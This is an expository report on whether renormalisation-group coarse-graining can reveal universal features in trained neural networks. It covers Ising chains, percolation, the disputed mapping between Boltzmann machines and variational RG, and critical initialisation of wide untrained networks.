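# Renormalisation-group coarse-graining as a way to find universal features in trained neural networks, and where it fails

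## What renormalisation does, and what a universal feature would be

The renormalisation group (RG) is a method from statistical physics for working out how the description of a system changes as one looks at it less closely. A physicist removes the finest detail, rewrites what is left in the same form as before, and repeats. Some numbers in the description grow with each repetition and others shrink, and the ones that remain govern how the system behaves on large scales. The intuitive picture came from Leo Kadanoff, whose idea, as Jona-Lasinio recounts in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, was that a magnet near its critical temperature behaves as if it consisted of rigid blocks of any size. Kenneth Wilson turned this into a way of calculating around 1970 and won the 1982 Nobel Prize in physics for it. Despite its name, RG is not a group in the mathematical sense, because every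 operation in a group has an inverse and the fine detail cannot be recovered from the coarse description.

Researchers have been trying the method on artificial neural networks since about 2014. The RG explains how a fluid and a magnet, which have nothing in common at the level of atoms, can obey the same laws near their critical points. Two neural networks that start from different random numbers also differ in nearly every internal detail, yet they often behave alike. An RG-type procedure that removed the differences and kept what the networks share would be a principled way to find universal features. To judge whether any procedure does that, one needs to know what an RG step is.

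### Thinning out a chain of spins

The Ising model is a toy model of a magnet. In one dimension, it is a long row of sites, each with a spin S of +1 or −1, and only neighbours interact. Each pair of neighbours multiplies the probability of an arrangement by e^K if their spins agree and by e^−K if they disagree. The coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. The spins are independent coin flips at K = 0 and line up in long runs when K is large.

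Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, go through the standard step, which removes every second spin. Take three neighbours and get rid of the middle one by adding up the weights for its two possible values. If the outer two agree, the total is e^2K + e^−2K. If they disagree, the total is 2. Now ask what direct coupling K′ between the outer two would favour agreement by the same ratio. The answer is

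K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K, or equivalently tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

So the thinned chain is again an Ising chain, exactly, with half the spins and a weaker coupling. (A constant factor is left over. It enters the free energy and has no effect on which arrangements are likely.)

After coarse-graining, the second half of the step is rescaling. The surviving spins are two lattice spacings apart, so we double the unit of length to make their spacing one again. This leaves the spins and their correlations unchanged, but two spins that were ten sites apart are now five sites apart. The correlation length, the distance over which spins still influence each other noticeably, therefore halves at every step, as Holovatch (2018) notes in *Introduction to renormalization*. At K = 1, the first step reduces it from about 3.7 spacings to 1.8.

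Repeating the step from K = 1 takes the coupling to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, then 0.01. This path is the RG flow. It approaches K = 0, which is a fixed point, meaning that the step leaves it unchanged. The spins there are independent, and they stay independent when some are removed. The only other fixed point is K = ∞, where the temperature is zero and every spin agrees. Any finite coupling drifts from there towards K = 0, though the drift can take many steps when K is very large, because each step then reduces K by only about 0.35. A phase transition would need a fixed point at some finite K with the flow running away from it on both sides. The chain has no such point, which is how Singh and Singh recover the old result that a one-dimensional Ising magnet has no phase transition.

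Most cases are less clean than this example, and even in physics the coarse-graining step has to be chosen well. Singh and Singh also treat a chain in which two couplings alternate, K₁, K₂, K₁, K₂. Removing two spins out of every three leaves a chain that still alternates, so one can follow both couplings. Removing every second spin merges the two couplings into one, which leaves no new K₂ to compare with the old. Both choices give the right free energy, but only the first gives a flow in the two couplings. The problem is worse in two dimensions. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, note that removing spins naively from a flat lattice produces an exact description full of long-range interactions. Cutting these off by hand restores locality, the property that each variable interacts mainly with its neighbours, but the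 description is then no longer exact.

### Adding up random numbers

The second example is the central limit theorem, which involves no lattice. Loosely, the sum of many independent small influences follows a bell curve, or Gaussian, whatever the individual influences look like. Jona-Lasinio derives this as an RG calculation. It starts with many independent random numbers from one distribution, groups them in pairs, and replaces each pair by its sum (the coarse-graining) divided by √2 (the rescaling).

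Cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, are the easiest way to follow what happens. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness (dividing it by the variance to the power 3/2 gives the skewness), and the fourth reflects how heavy the tails are. Cumulants of independent variables add, so summing two variables with the same distribution doubles each cumulant. Dividing the sum by √2 then multiplies the r-th cumulant by 2^(−r/2). Each step therefore multiplies the r-th cumulant by 2^(1−r/2), as Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025) write in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*.

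| Cumulant | Factor per step | After ten steps | Name for this behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (mean) | 1.41 | × 32 | relevant |
| 2nd (variance) | 1 | unchanged | marginal |
| 3rd (lopsidedness) | 0.71 | ÷ 32 | irrelevant |
| 4th (tails) | 0.5 | ÷ 1,024 | irrelevant |

The last column uses the subject's central terms. A departure from a fixed point is relevant if it grows under the RG step, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it does neither. These terms describe behaviour under one particular step, not importance in general. Here the fixed points are the Gaussians with mean zero, one for each value of the variance. Because the mean is relevant, the usual statement of the theorem subtracts it before summing; otherwise a nonzero mean would grow without bound.

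*Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) illustrates the rule with a loaded coin that scores +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, a distribution far from Gaussian. It adds the tosses in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on for six rounds, so that each final number is the total of 64 tosses. These totals have mean 51.2 and variance 23.0, and their distribution is already close to a bell curve. The skewness falls by a factor of eight, from −2.67 for a single toss to −0.33 for the totals.

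All the distributions that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class. Dice rolls, coin flips and measurement errors belong to the same class once we subtract their means and match their variances.

The choice of rescaling affects which features survive coarse-graining, even when the variables and their grouping stay the same. Without the division by √2, the variance would double at every step, so the distribution would keep spreading and there would be no fixed point. Dividing by 2 instead, to take averages, would make the factor 2^(1−r). The mean would then be marginal and the variance irrelevant, and every distribution would collapse onto a single value, which is the law of large numbers.

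This example also has no notion of near and far. The variables are independent and identically distributed, so we can pair them in any order. Once they influence each other, the order matters. Jona-Lasinio works through a model in which blocks of spins tend to align with each other. At high temperature the central limit theorem still holds. At one critical temperature the fluctuations grow too fast for the square-root rule, and we need a different normalisation to get a sensible limit, which may or may not be Gaussian. Jona-Lasinio writes that physicists found they could characterise a critical point by its deviations from the central limit theorem.

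### Critical exponents, and the price of universality

A critical exponent requires a phase transition at a finite parameter value, and percolation is the simplest example. In percolation, each site of a large lattice is filled at random with probability p. When p is small, the filled sites form small, separate clusters. Above a threshold p_c, one cluster spans the lattice. Near p_c, the typical cluster size grows as |p − p_c|^−ν, where ν is a critical exponent.

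Stauffer (2007), in *Scaling Properties, Fractals, and the Renormalisation Group Approach to Percolation*, gives an RG step for the triangular lattice that needs only school algebra. The step groups the sites into triangles and replaces each triangle with one site, which counts as filled if at least two of the three were. If each original site is filled with probability p, the new probability is p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p), with fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. Starting from 0.52, repeated steps give 0.53, 0.545, 0.567 and so on towards 1, while a start slightly below ½ leads to 0. Near ½, each step multiplies the distance from the threshold by 3/2 and shrinks all lengths by a factor of √3, because three sites have become one in two dimensions. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* combines these two factors to get ν = ln √3 / ln 1.5, or about 1.355, which is close to the exact value of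 4/3 for such a crude rule.

The exponent is the same for every two-dimensional lattice, but the threshold depends on the lattice. It is 0.5 for the triangular lattice, about 0.593 for the square and 0.697 for the honeycomb. Predicting whether a particular honeycomb filter will clog requires knowing the threshold, which the universality class does not determine.

Real materials show the same split. Holovatch lists magnets, such as iron fluoride and manganese fluoride, that have the same critical exponents as simple fluids such as xenon and carbon dioxide. In all of them, an order parameter (the magnetisation, or the difference in density between liquid and gas) falls to zero at the critical temperature, following a power law with an exponent close to 0.326. The universality class depends mostly on the dimension of space and the symmetry of the order parameter, so materials in the same class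 can differ in their chemistry and critical temperature.

Renormalisation finds universal features by erasing detail, and the loss can be large. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) compares the process to focusing. Many irrelevant couplings fade until one fixed point represents a continuum of different systems. *Theories of Matter* (2010) adds that many details of a full solution may be unavailable from the fixed point alone. In the extreme case of the spin chain, every chain with a finite coupling flows to K = 0. These chains all belong to one class, but the property they share, that spins far enough apart are independent, is nearly trivial. Greenspan and colleagues see the same danger in neural networks, where endless coarse-graining would end in meaningless noise. They propose stopping at the scale where one measures the behaviour of interest.

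Philosophers of physics disagree about what explains universality. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) reports that Robert Batterman explains it by the principled elimination of details, while Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger reply that the members of a universality class behave alike because they share certain features with the idealised model. The second view sounds more promising for finding shared structure, although the common features in the physical cases are very general properties, such as dimension and symmetry, rather than a list of parts. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) prefers the word "commonality" or "similarity" to "universality", which would have avoided some confusion here.

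### Neural networks and their features

An artificial neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It passes its input through a sequence of layers, each made up of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the input to the next layer. A transformer, the network behind current language models, has extra machinery for moving information between the words of a text, but the same terms apply.

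*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system by four ingredients: the architecture (how many layers, how wide, how they connect), the data, the task, expressed as a loss that measures how badly the network is doing, and the learning rule. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A different random start, or seed, gives different final weights even when all else is equal.

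In an ordinary fully connected layer, swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes, so a neuron's position in its layer is arbitrary. This matters for the RG because, in the spin chain, position determined which spins interact and which one to remove next.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field's basic unit is the feature. Greenspan and colleagues observe that people use the word both for a property of the data that a model can learn and for the part of the model that represents it. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction or pattern in its activations. A language model might have one feature that is active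 on French text and another on the names of scientists.

Interpretability has its own universality hypothesis, which developed independently of the RG. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) states it as the suggestion that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits, where a circuit is a group of components that together carry out a recognisable piece of the computation. If small networks trained on one task can instead learn completely unrelated circuits, then a large language model may contain many unrelated circuits for that task at once, and an explanation of one model would help little in understanding another.

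### Three things "universal" can mean

Both traditions use the word "universality", and Simon and colleagues' comparison of deep learning with physics sets common representations across models next to critical phenomena and RG flow. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't justify inferring one kind of universality from another. A claim of universality may concern an exponent, a compact description or the features themselves, and none of these implies the others without further argument.

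Two systems share an exponent when some measured quantity follows a power law with the same power in both. For networks, the usual candidate is how fast errors fall as the amount of data or the size of the model grows. But an exponent is a single number, so two networks could share it and still represent their inputs quite differently.

A shared low-dimensional description is a stronger finding. It means coarse-graining reduces both systems to the same few variables and couplings, and that these predict the behaviour of interest. Greenspan and colleagues hope for roughly this when they write of effective features whose order of relevance should not change wildly under small changes of data, starting point or architecture. They concede there is no fundamental reason for neural networks to have the fixed points that would guarantee it.

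Finally, shared features are individual directions or patterns in one model that have counterparts in another. A claim that models share features must define what counts as a counterpart. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that two networks trained from different seeds learn the same features only up to a rotation, meaning that the directions match only after a suitable rotation of one network's activation space. Whether such a pair shares its features therefore depends on whether the matching test allows rotations. The claim must also specify what varied between the models. *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticises the literature for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question, when it is several questions with different answers. Most of the evidence on how far trained models share features comes from comparing them directly.

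Two systems can belong to the same universality class without having matching parts. Xenon and manganese fluoride share critical exponents, and physicists describe both near their critical points with the same simple field theory. Yet xenon is a fluid of moving atoms, while manganese fluoride is a crystal with magnetic moments fixed in place, so a search for matching parts would find none. Conversely, finding a partner in one network for every feature in another would be very useful for interpretability, but it would not place either network in a universality class, because it would involve no coarse-graining.

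### Four questions for every case

Researchers use the word "renormalisation" for quite different operations on networks. Four questions help determine how much of the physics applies to each operation, and how much we can learn about universal features from a given result.

1. What does the step remove, and what happens to the remainder? In the spin chain one sums over the missing spins, and the sum gives the survivors a new coupling that makes up for the loss. Simply deleting every second spin would leave the others with no coupling at all. Deleting parts of a network and averaging over them may differ just as much.

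2. What orders fine to coarse? In a magnet it is distance. Neural networks have no agreed equivalent, and depth, the strength of a pattern in the data and the correlation between neurons are all candidates. A poor choice can remove the very thing that mattered.

3. Is there a rescaling step? Without one, the numbers before and after are in different units, and talk of a fixed point has no clear meaning. Physicists can lean on units of measurement here. In a network everything is dimensionless, and Greenspan and colleagues say that the principle which should replace them is currently unknown.

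4. What did the researchers compare across trained models? Some results concern networks with random weights that have never seen any data. Others follow a flow inside one trained network, and a tidy flow there leaves open whether a second network, with another seed, would end up in the same place. The most useful comparisons vary the seed, the data or the architecture, one at a time, and check whether the thing that survived coarse-graining in one model also survives in the others.

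## Boltzmann machines trained on magnet configurations

Physicists first tied the RG to deep learning through networks trained on snapshots of magnets. This was a sensible place to start because they already knew what a correct coarse-graining of the Ising model looks like and could check a network against it. Cédric Bény made one of the earliest comparisons in 2013 by showing how to turn a quantum coarse-graining scheme into a learning algorithm. Mehta and Schwab (2014) made the idea famous with *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, where they argued that a certain kind of deep network carries out an RG procedure that Kadanoff devised in the 1970s.

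### Visible and hidden spins

The network in question is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) learns a probability distribution and needs no labels, which makes it a case of unsupervised learning. It has two layers of spins with values ±1. The visible spins v hold the data, for example one snapshot of a magnet. The hidden spins h are extra variables that help to account for patterns in the data. Every visible spin couples to every hidden spin through an adjustable weight W, and spins in the same layer do not couple at all, hence "restricted". The machine has an energy function

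E(v, h) = −Σ v_i W_ij h_j − Σ c_i v_i − Σ b_j h_j,

where c and b are biases, and each joint arrangement has probability p(v, h) = e^−E(v,h) / 𝒵, with 𝒵 the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Summing over all hidden arrangements gives p(v), the machine's model of the data. The visible spins have no direct couplings, but the sum creates some, just as removing the middle one of three spins did in the spin chain.

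Training adjusts the weights to bring p(v) close to the true distribution P(v). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(v) ln [P(v)/p(v)], measures the difference between them and is zero only when they are equal. An exact calculation would require summing over every possible arrangement, so in practice people use contrastive divergence, a shortcut that compares the data with the machine's reconstruction of it. To make a deep network, one trains an RBM, trains a second RBM on the hidden spins of the first, and so on.

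### How the mapping works

Kadanoff's variational RG also adds hidden spins. Start with a magnet whose N spins have energy H(v), measured in units of the temperature, so that P(v) = e^−H(v) / Z. Introduce fewer than N hidden spins and tie them to the visible ones with a function T(v, h) that has adjustable parameters. Then sum over the visible spins:

e^−H′(h) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v)).

This defines H′, the energy function of the coarse magnet. To coarse-grain in two-by-two blocks, for instance, one would choose a T that ties each hidden spin to four visible ones. Kadanoff's method tunes the parameters until the free energy, −ln Z, is as nearly as possible the same before and after. The match is perfect if T satisfies what physicists call the trace condition:

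Σ_h e^T(v,h) = 1 for every v.

In that case e^T is simply the probability of h given v.

Mehta and Schwab take any RBM and define T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h). Substituting this into Kadanoff's equation cancels H(v) and leaves e^−H′(h) = Σ_v e^−E(v,h). Dividing the right-hand side by the constant 𝒵 gives the RBM's distribution over its hidden spins, so the coarse magnet and the hidden layer have the same energy function.

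So far this holds for every RBM, trained or untrained, because the definition of T guarantees it. Mehta and Schwab themselves point out that the correspondence does not rely on the form of E. Training only comes in with the trace condition. If we write the machine's model of the data as p(v) = e^−H_m(v) / 𝒵, then summing over the hidden spins gives

Σ_h e^T(v,h) = e^(H(v) − H_m(v)).

This equals 1 for every v only if H_m = H, which means that the machine reproduces the data distribution exactly. So only a perfectly trained RBM corresponds to an exact step of variational RG. When training is imperfect, the two methods also optimise different quantities, since Kadanoff's minimises a mismatch in free energy and RBM training minimises the KL divergence.

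The algebra is correct, but perfect learning need not involve any coarse-graining. In the spin chain, removing a spin left its two neighbours directly coupled. We can reverse that step and, for example, replace every bond in an Ising magnet by a hidden spin with suitable weights. The result is an RBM that reproduces the magnet exactly and satisfies the trace condition. On a square lattice it has two hidden spins for every visible one, and each hidden spin couples to only one pair of neighbours. The mapping allows this machine, although Kadanoff's scheme excludes it by requiring fewer hidden spins than visible ones.

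### Blocks in a trained stack

For the one-dimensional chain, Mehta and Schwab built a deep network in which each layer removes half of the spins. They set its weights from the known RG formula, without training, and half of the visible spins have no connection to the hidden layer.

Their two-dimensional experiment did involve learning. They simulated a 40 × 40 Ising magnet at a temperature of about 2.45, in units where the critical temperature is 2.27. They then trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins on 20,000 snapshots, or 40,000 according to their appendix. They also penalised the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero.

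They multiplied the weight matrices from the visible layer up to a hidden spin to see what that spin responds to. The product is a 40 × 40 map of the spin's influence, called its "receptive field". The maps showed compact patches that were roughly equal in size within a layer and larger in higher layers, much like Kadanoff's blocks. From the 25 spins at the top, the network could reconstruct the broad light and dark regions of a snapshot with 64 times as many spins.

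The patches are a real finding because Mehta and Schwab did not specify which spins were neighbours. But they fixed the fourfold reduction per layer and set the penalty strong enough to rule out all-to-all connections. Given those choices, any compression method would probably find compact patches in data where nearby spins resemble each other. They also did not measure the couplings between hidden spins, so they had no flow to compare with the RG's. Iso, Shiba and Yokoo make the same criticism in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* (2018), arguing that the local structure suggests a similarity but does not show that the learned weights generate an RG flow.

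### The dispute over the word "exact"

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) disputed the mapping with a counterexample in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*. Physicists often call an RG step exact when it preserves the free energy. This is not equivalent to the trace condition, although Mehta and Schwab had written that it was. Suppose the visible spin is a fair coin, with H = 0 for both faces and Z = 2. Add a hidden coin and set e^T to ¾ whenever the visible coin shows heads and ¼ whenever it shows tails, regardless of the hidden coin. The values for the four combinations add up to 2, so the free energy has not changed, but the visible coin now lands heads three times out of four. An RG step can therefore preserve the free energy exactly even when the corresponding machine gives the wrong distribution for the data.

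Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* that they had never meant to rely on the free energy, a single number that is "entirely insufficient". They said that their mapping needs the stronger trace condition and that the "if and only if" in their paper was a typo. The counterexample breaks the trace condition (in the coin version, the sums are 3/2 and 1/2 instead of 1). They are right on this point, and the counterexample does not refute the mapping as they restated it.

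Lin and colleagues replied in a revised version that the trace condition isn't enough either. Two systems that do not interact satisfy it trivially, so by this standard one would count as a renormalized version of the other. In the coin example, suppose the hidden coin is fair and independent of the visible one, with e^T = ½ throughout. The trace condition holds, but the hidden coin carries no information about the visible one. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2020) later made the same point with a general construction. If the joint distribution is the product of the visible and hidden distributions, it satisfies all the equations of the mapping but leaves the two layers uncorrelated.

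This shortcut would not quite work for an RBM trained on magnet configurations. If its hidden spins were independent of the visible ones, its visible spins would also be independent of each other, but the spins of a magnet are correlated. The architecture and the data rule out the shortcut, and the mapping plays no part.

Lin and colleagues' more serious objection is that an unsupervised learner has only raw data, which doesn't indicate which features are signal and which are noise. Someone who renormalises a magnet has decided in advance to preserve large-scale quantities such as the magnetisation, so Lin and colleagues conclude that renormalisation resembles supervised learning. They also require the coarse description to keep the same form as the original, with only its parameters changed, because otherwise one cannot repeat the step and follow a flow. RBM training doesn't enforce this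 requirement or the preservation of chosen quantities. Schwab and Mehta's reply explicitly set aside the wider claims about RG and neural networks, so it left this objection unanswered. I think this is the objection that matters for finding universal features.

### A flow in the opposite direction

In a two-dimensional magnet, the critical temperature is an unstable fixed point. An RG step makes a magnet slightly above it look hotter and one slightly below it look colder. Iso and colleagues checked whether a trained RBM does the same.

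They simulated 10 × 10 lattices at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6, taking 1,000 snapshots at each, and trained RBMs with 16 to 400 hidden spins on all the snapshots together. They then gave a trained machine a fresh snapshot, generated hidden spins from it, generated new visible spins from those, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. A separate network, trained with labels, estimated the temperature of the generated visible spins.

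The snapshots moved towards the critical temperature. With 64 hidden spins, those that began at temperature 0 peaked there after only a few passes, those that began at 6 took about 50, and those that began at 2.25 stayed put. What happened with other machines depended on their size and training data:

| Training temperatures | Hidden spins | Where the snapshots ended up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 16, 36, 64, 81 or 100 | critical temperature |
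| 0 to 6 | 225 or 400 | high temperature |
| 4 to 6 only | 64 or 225 | high temperature |
| 0 only | 64 or 225 | low temperature |

The result did not change when Iso and colleagues removed the snapshots at 2.25 and 2.5, the two temperatures nearest the critical temperature, from the full training set. They conjecture that critical snapshots act as attractors because they contain clusters of every size, and so combine the features of snapshots at all the other temperatures. They suspect that oversized hidden layers learn too much noise, which resembles snapshots of a hot magnet.

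The reversed direction of the flow is weaker evidence against the mapping than it seems, because each pass takes in 100 spins and returns 100, so it does no coarse-graining. Alternating between the layers is the standard way to sample from an RBM's own distribution p(v), so the end of the flow shows what the machine has learned to generate. A perfect learner would generate the whole range of training temperatures. A peak at one temperature therefore suggests imperfect learning, and the mapping is exact only for perfect learners. The experiment does rule out the loose claim that running a trained RBM amounts to running the RG.

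Iso and colleagues also compared separately trained machines, which is rare in this literature. Five machines of different sizes behaved alike in that they shared an attractor, but their internal structure varied. Since the numbering of hidden spins is arbitrary, the team examined the matrix WWᵀ, which records how strongly the hidden layer links each pair of visible spins. With 16 hidden spins, neighbouring sites were strongly linked, but with 400 the matrix was nearly diagonal, so each site was strongly linked only to itself.

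### One layer against one RG step

De Mello Koch and colleagues repeated the flow experiment with 81 hidden spins and 1.2 million snapshots, and used a sharper test than temperature. In a critical Ising magnet, the correlation between values of a quantity at two points a distance r apart falls off as r^−2Δ, and theory gives the exponent Δ exactly. Δ is 1/8 for the spins, a slow decay that mainly probes large scales, and 1 for the local energy (the product of a spin with the sum of its neighbours), which probes finer structure.

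The machine reproduced the magnet's large-scale pattern but missed part of its fine structure. Flows with measured temperatures of 2.2 and 2.3 gave spin exponents slightly below and slightly above 1/8, as expected, and a separate estimate from the average magnetisation converged to 0.125 after 26 passes. The energy exponent, which tests the fine structure, did not converge at any of three temperatures. The small lattice does not explain this failure, since ordinary simulated snapshots gave energy exponents of 1.01 on a 9 × 9 lattice and 1.02 on a 10 × 10 one, with errors of about 0.05. The spin exponent describes the magnet, so recovering it does not put the network itself in a universality class.

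They then compared one trained layer directly with one RG step. They averaged two-by-two blocks in 30,000 near-critical snapshots of a 32 × 32 lattice to get a 16 × 16 lattice, then repeated the step to get 8 × 8. They also trained a stack of RBMs with layers of the same sizes (1,024, 256 and 64 spins) and mapped each hidden spin's correlation with every visible spin. Block averaging produces one bright spot per map, at the block's location, and the trained layers also produced bright spots.

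To quantify the resemblance, the researchers measured how similar a map's values are at two sites a given distance apart. For both methods, the similarity fell roughly linearly with distance and by a comparable amount, of order 10⁻⁴, although the RBM curves had an offset that they could not explain. A larger test, going from 48 × 48 to 24 × 24, showed the same decline with a slight rise at the longest distances. The rise suggests that some hidden spins respond to several separate patches, which a block spin never does.

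The RBMs matched block averaging less well in the temperature test. Three rounds of block averaging on a 64 × 64 lattice gave measured temperatures of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11, close to the doubling per step that de Mello Koch and colleagues expected. That rule is rough, because in theory it is the distance from the critical temperature that doubles near the critical point, rather than the temperature itself. In a stack of three RBMs with matching layer sizes, snapshots that started at or below the critical temperature were near it after the first layer, rose to a high temperature in the second, and stayed there in the third. Snapshots that started at 2.7 were cooler after the third layer than after the second. A single layer can therefore closely resemble one block-averaging step even if the stack does not follow an RG flow.

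### Choosing what predicts the distance

If ordinary training lacks a criterion of relevance, one can supply it. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed to choose the hidden spins of a block so that they reveal as much as possible about the block's distant environment. The measure is the mutual information,

I(h, e) = Σ p(h, e) log [p(h, e) / (p(h) p(e))],

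where e stands for the spins of the environment. With logarithms to base 2, it gives the number of bits that one learns about e by seeing h, and it is zero if the two are independent.

A four-spin example shows how the mutual-information rule differs from RBM training. Suppose a block contains two spins, a and b, that always agree with each other but are independent of the rest of the magnet. It also contains a spin c that agrees with a distant spin d three times out of four. An RBM with a single hidden spin can model only one of these correlations well. Modelling the pair a and b lowers the KL divergence by 1 bit, while modelling the link between c and d lowers it by only 0.19 bits, so training favours the pair. The mutual-information rule selects c instead, because a and b carry no information about distant spins. RBM training lowers the KL divergence by reproducing correlations at any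 distance, and in many datasets the strongest ones are short-range.

For the one-dimensional Ising chain, Koch-Janusz and Ringel show that their rule gives the standard step of keeping every second spin. They argue that in general it selects the combinations of spins that physicists call most relevant. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) develops the rule into a proposed general principle for choosing RG steps. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) reports a formal proof of its optimality, at least for critical systems in equilibrium.

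Bertoni and Renes (2021) argue for nearly the reverse of this criterion in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information*. They say coarse-graining should preserve short-range mutual information if the aim is to avoid long-range couplings in the coarse description. Those couplings make naive thinning awkward in two dimensions. The best choice of coarse variables therefore depends on their purpose, even for magnets, where the objective is explicit and the lattice is known. Both criteria also need a notion of distance like the one a lattice provides, which the neurons of a fully connected layer lack.

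### What became of the analogy

The mapping between deep networks and the RG spread faster than the objections to it. *Holography as deep learning* (2017) treated it as established and concluded that one can map deep networks exactly to the RG. The review *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020) called it a very rigorous framework for explaining how deep networks learn, and *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) described the 2014 paper as "very influential". The thesis *A Deep Dive into the Connections* (2023) revisited the RBM stacks and still found the similarity in two dimensions compelling. De Mello Koch and colleagues were more careful. They found their results encouraging but said that one model of a magnet cannot support general conclusions about deep learning.

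In *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*, Gong and Xia (2022) set out to prove the boldest claim, that training an ordinary deep network on the one-dimensional Ising chain is equivalent to the RG. They objected that the 2014 mapping leaves out training and covers only RBMs. In their theorem, the coupling J_t that they assign to the network's outputs at training time t tends to 0 as training goes on, and 0 is also the stable fixed point of the chain.

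Gong and Xia assume that the optimal value of every weight is zero, so the fully trained network outputs ½ for every input and has not extracted any features. They define J_t by requiring a partition function of the outputs, multiplied by an adjustable factor e^(N g(t)), to equal that of the chain. They then choose g(t) so that J_t goes to 0. Other choices give other limits. For example, if g stays at zero, a chain with coupling 1 and half as many outputs as inputs ends at J = 3.5, with the same network and the same training. The agreement with the RG fixed point therefore comes from the choice of g.

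## Activation functions sorted into classes in untrained networks

Physicists can calculate a neural network's universality class, rather than argue for it by analogy, when the network is very wide and its weights still have their random initial values. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida calculate how a signal changes as it passes through many layers of such a network. The result depends on the activation function, and activation functions fall into a few classes.

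### A recursion for the variance

Take a fully connected network with n neurons in every layer. Neuron i of the next layer computes

z_i = b_i + Σ W_ij σ(z_j),

where σ is the activation function and the numbers z, the values before σ acts on them, are the preactivations. Draw each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance C_W/n, and each bias from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance C_b. Then hold the input fixed and imagine redrawing the weights many times. Given the values in one layer, each preactivation in the next is a sum of independent Gaussian terms. It is therefore Gaussian too, and its variance is C_b plus C_W times the layer's average of σ(z)². In a very wide layer this average hardly changes from draw to draw, so we can replace it with its expected value:

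K′ = C_b + C_W g(K).

Here K is the variance of the preactivations in one layer, K′ is the variance in the next, and g(K) is the mean of σ(z)² when z is Gaussian with variance K. The size of the input determines K in the first layer.

Roberts and Yaida treat this as an RG flow. They integrate out the preactivations one layer at a time, much as the spin-chain step summed over every second spin, so deeper layers correspond to coarser descriptions. The flow has no separate rescaling step, but C_W serves the same purpose as dividing by √2 in the central limit theorem. The variance grows without limit if C_W is too large, and the signal dies away if it is too small. The randomness comes from the weights, so the flow describes a population of untrained networks rather than any one of them.

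### Fifty layers of ReLU

ReLU sets half of a Gaussian to zero, so g(K) = K/2. Without biases, each layer multiplies the variance K by C_W/2. A weight variance of 2/n therefore leaves K unchanged at any depth. At 1.8/n, each layer multiplies K by 0.9, and 0.5% of the variance is left after 50 layers. At 2.2/n, the variance grows 117-fold over the same depth.

Biases stop the variance from vanishing, but the difference in variance between inputs still nearly disappears with depth. With C_W = 1.8 and C_b = 0.1, the recursion has a fixed point at K = 1. After 50 layers, an input that starts at K = 3 ends up at 1.01, and one that starts at K = 0.5 ends up at 0.997.

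Roberts and Yaida require two kinds of difference between inputs to survive from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies a small difference in variance between two inputs by χ∥ = C_W g′(K). It multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs of equal size by χ⊥ = C_W ⟨σ′(z)²⟩, where the brackets denote the average over z. The second factor also governs whether the gradients used in training explode or vanish. Critical initialisation means choosing C_W and C_b so that both factors equal 1 at the fixed point. For ReLU both factors are C_W/2, which gives a weight variance of 2/n and no biases, a rule engineers already knew as Kaiming initialisation.

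### The classes

| Class | Examples | Critical C_W | Critical C_b | Variance at criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scale-invariant | ReLU, linear | 2 (ReLU), 1 (linear) | 0 | keeps its starting value |
| zero-variance | tanh, sine | 1 | 0 | falls as 1/depth |
| half-stable | SWISH, GELU | 1.99, 1.98 | 0.56, 0.17 | fixed point at 14.3 or 3.6 that attracts from one side only |
| no critical setting | sigmoid, softplus, z² | none | none | none |

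A scale-invariant function satisfies σ(λz) = λσ(z) for every positive λ. Since it has no preferred scale, every value of K is a fixed point.

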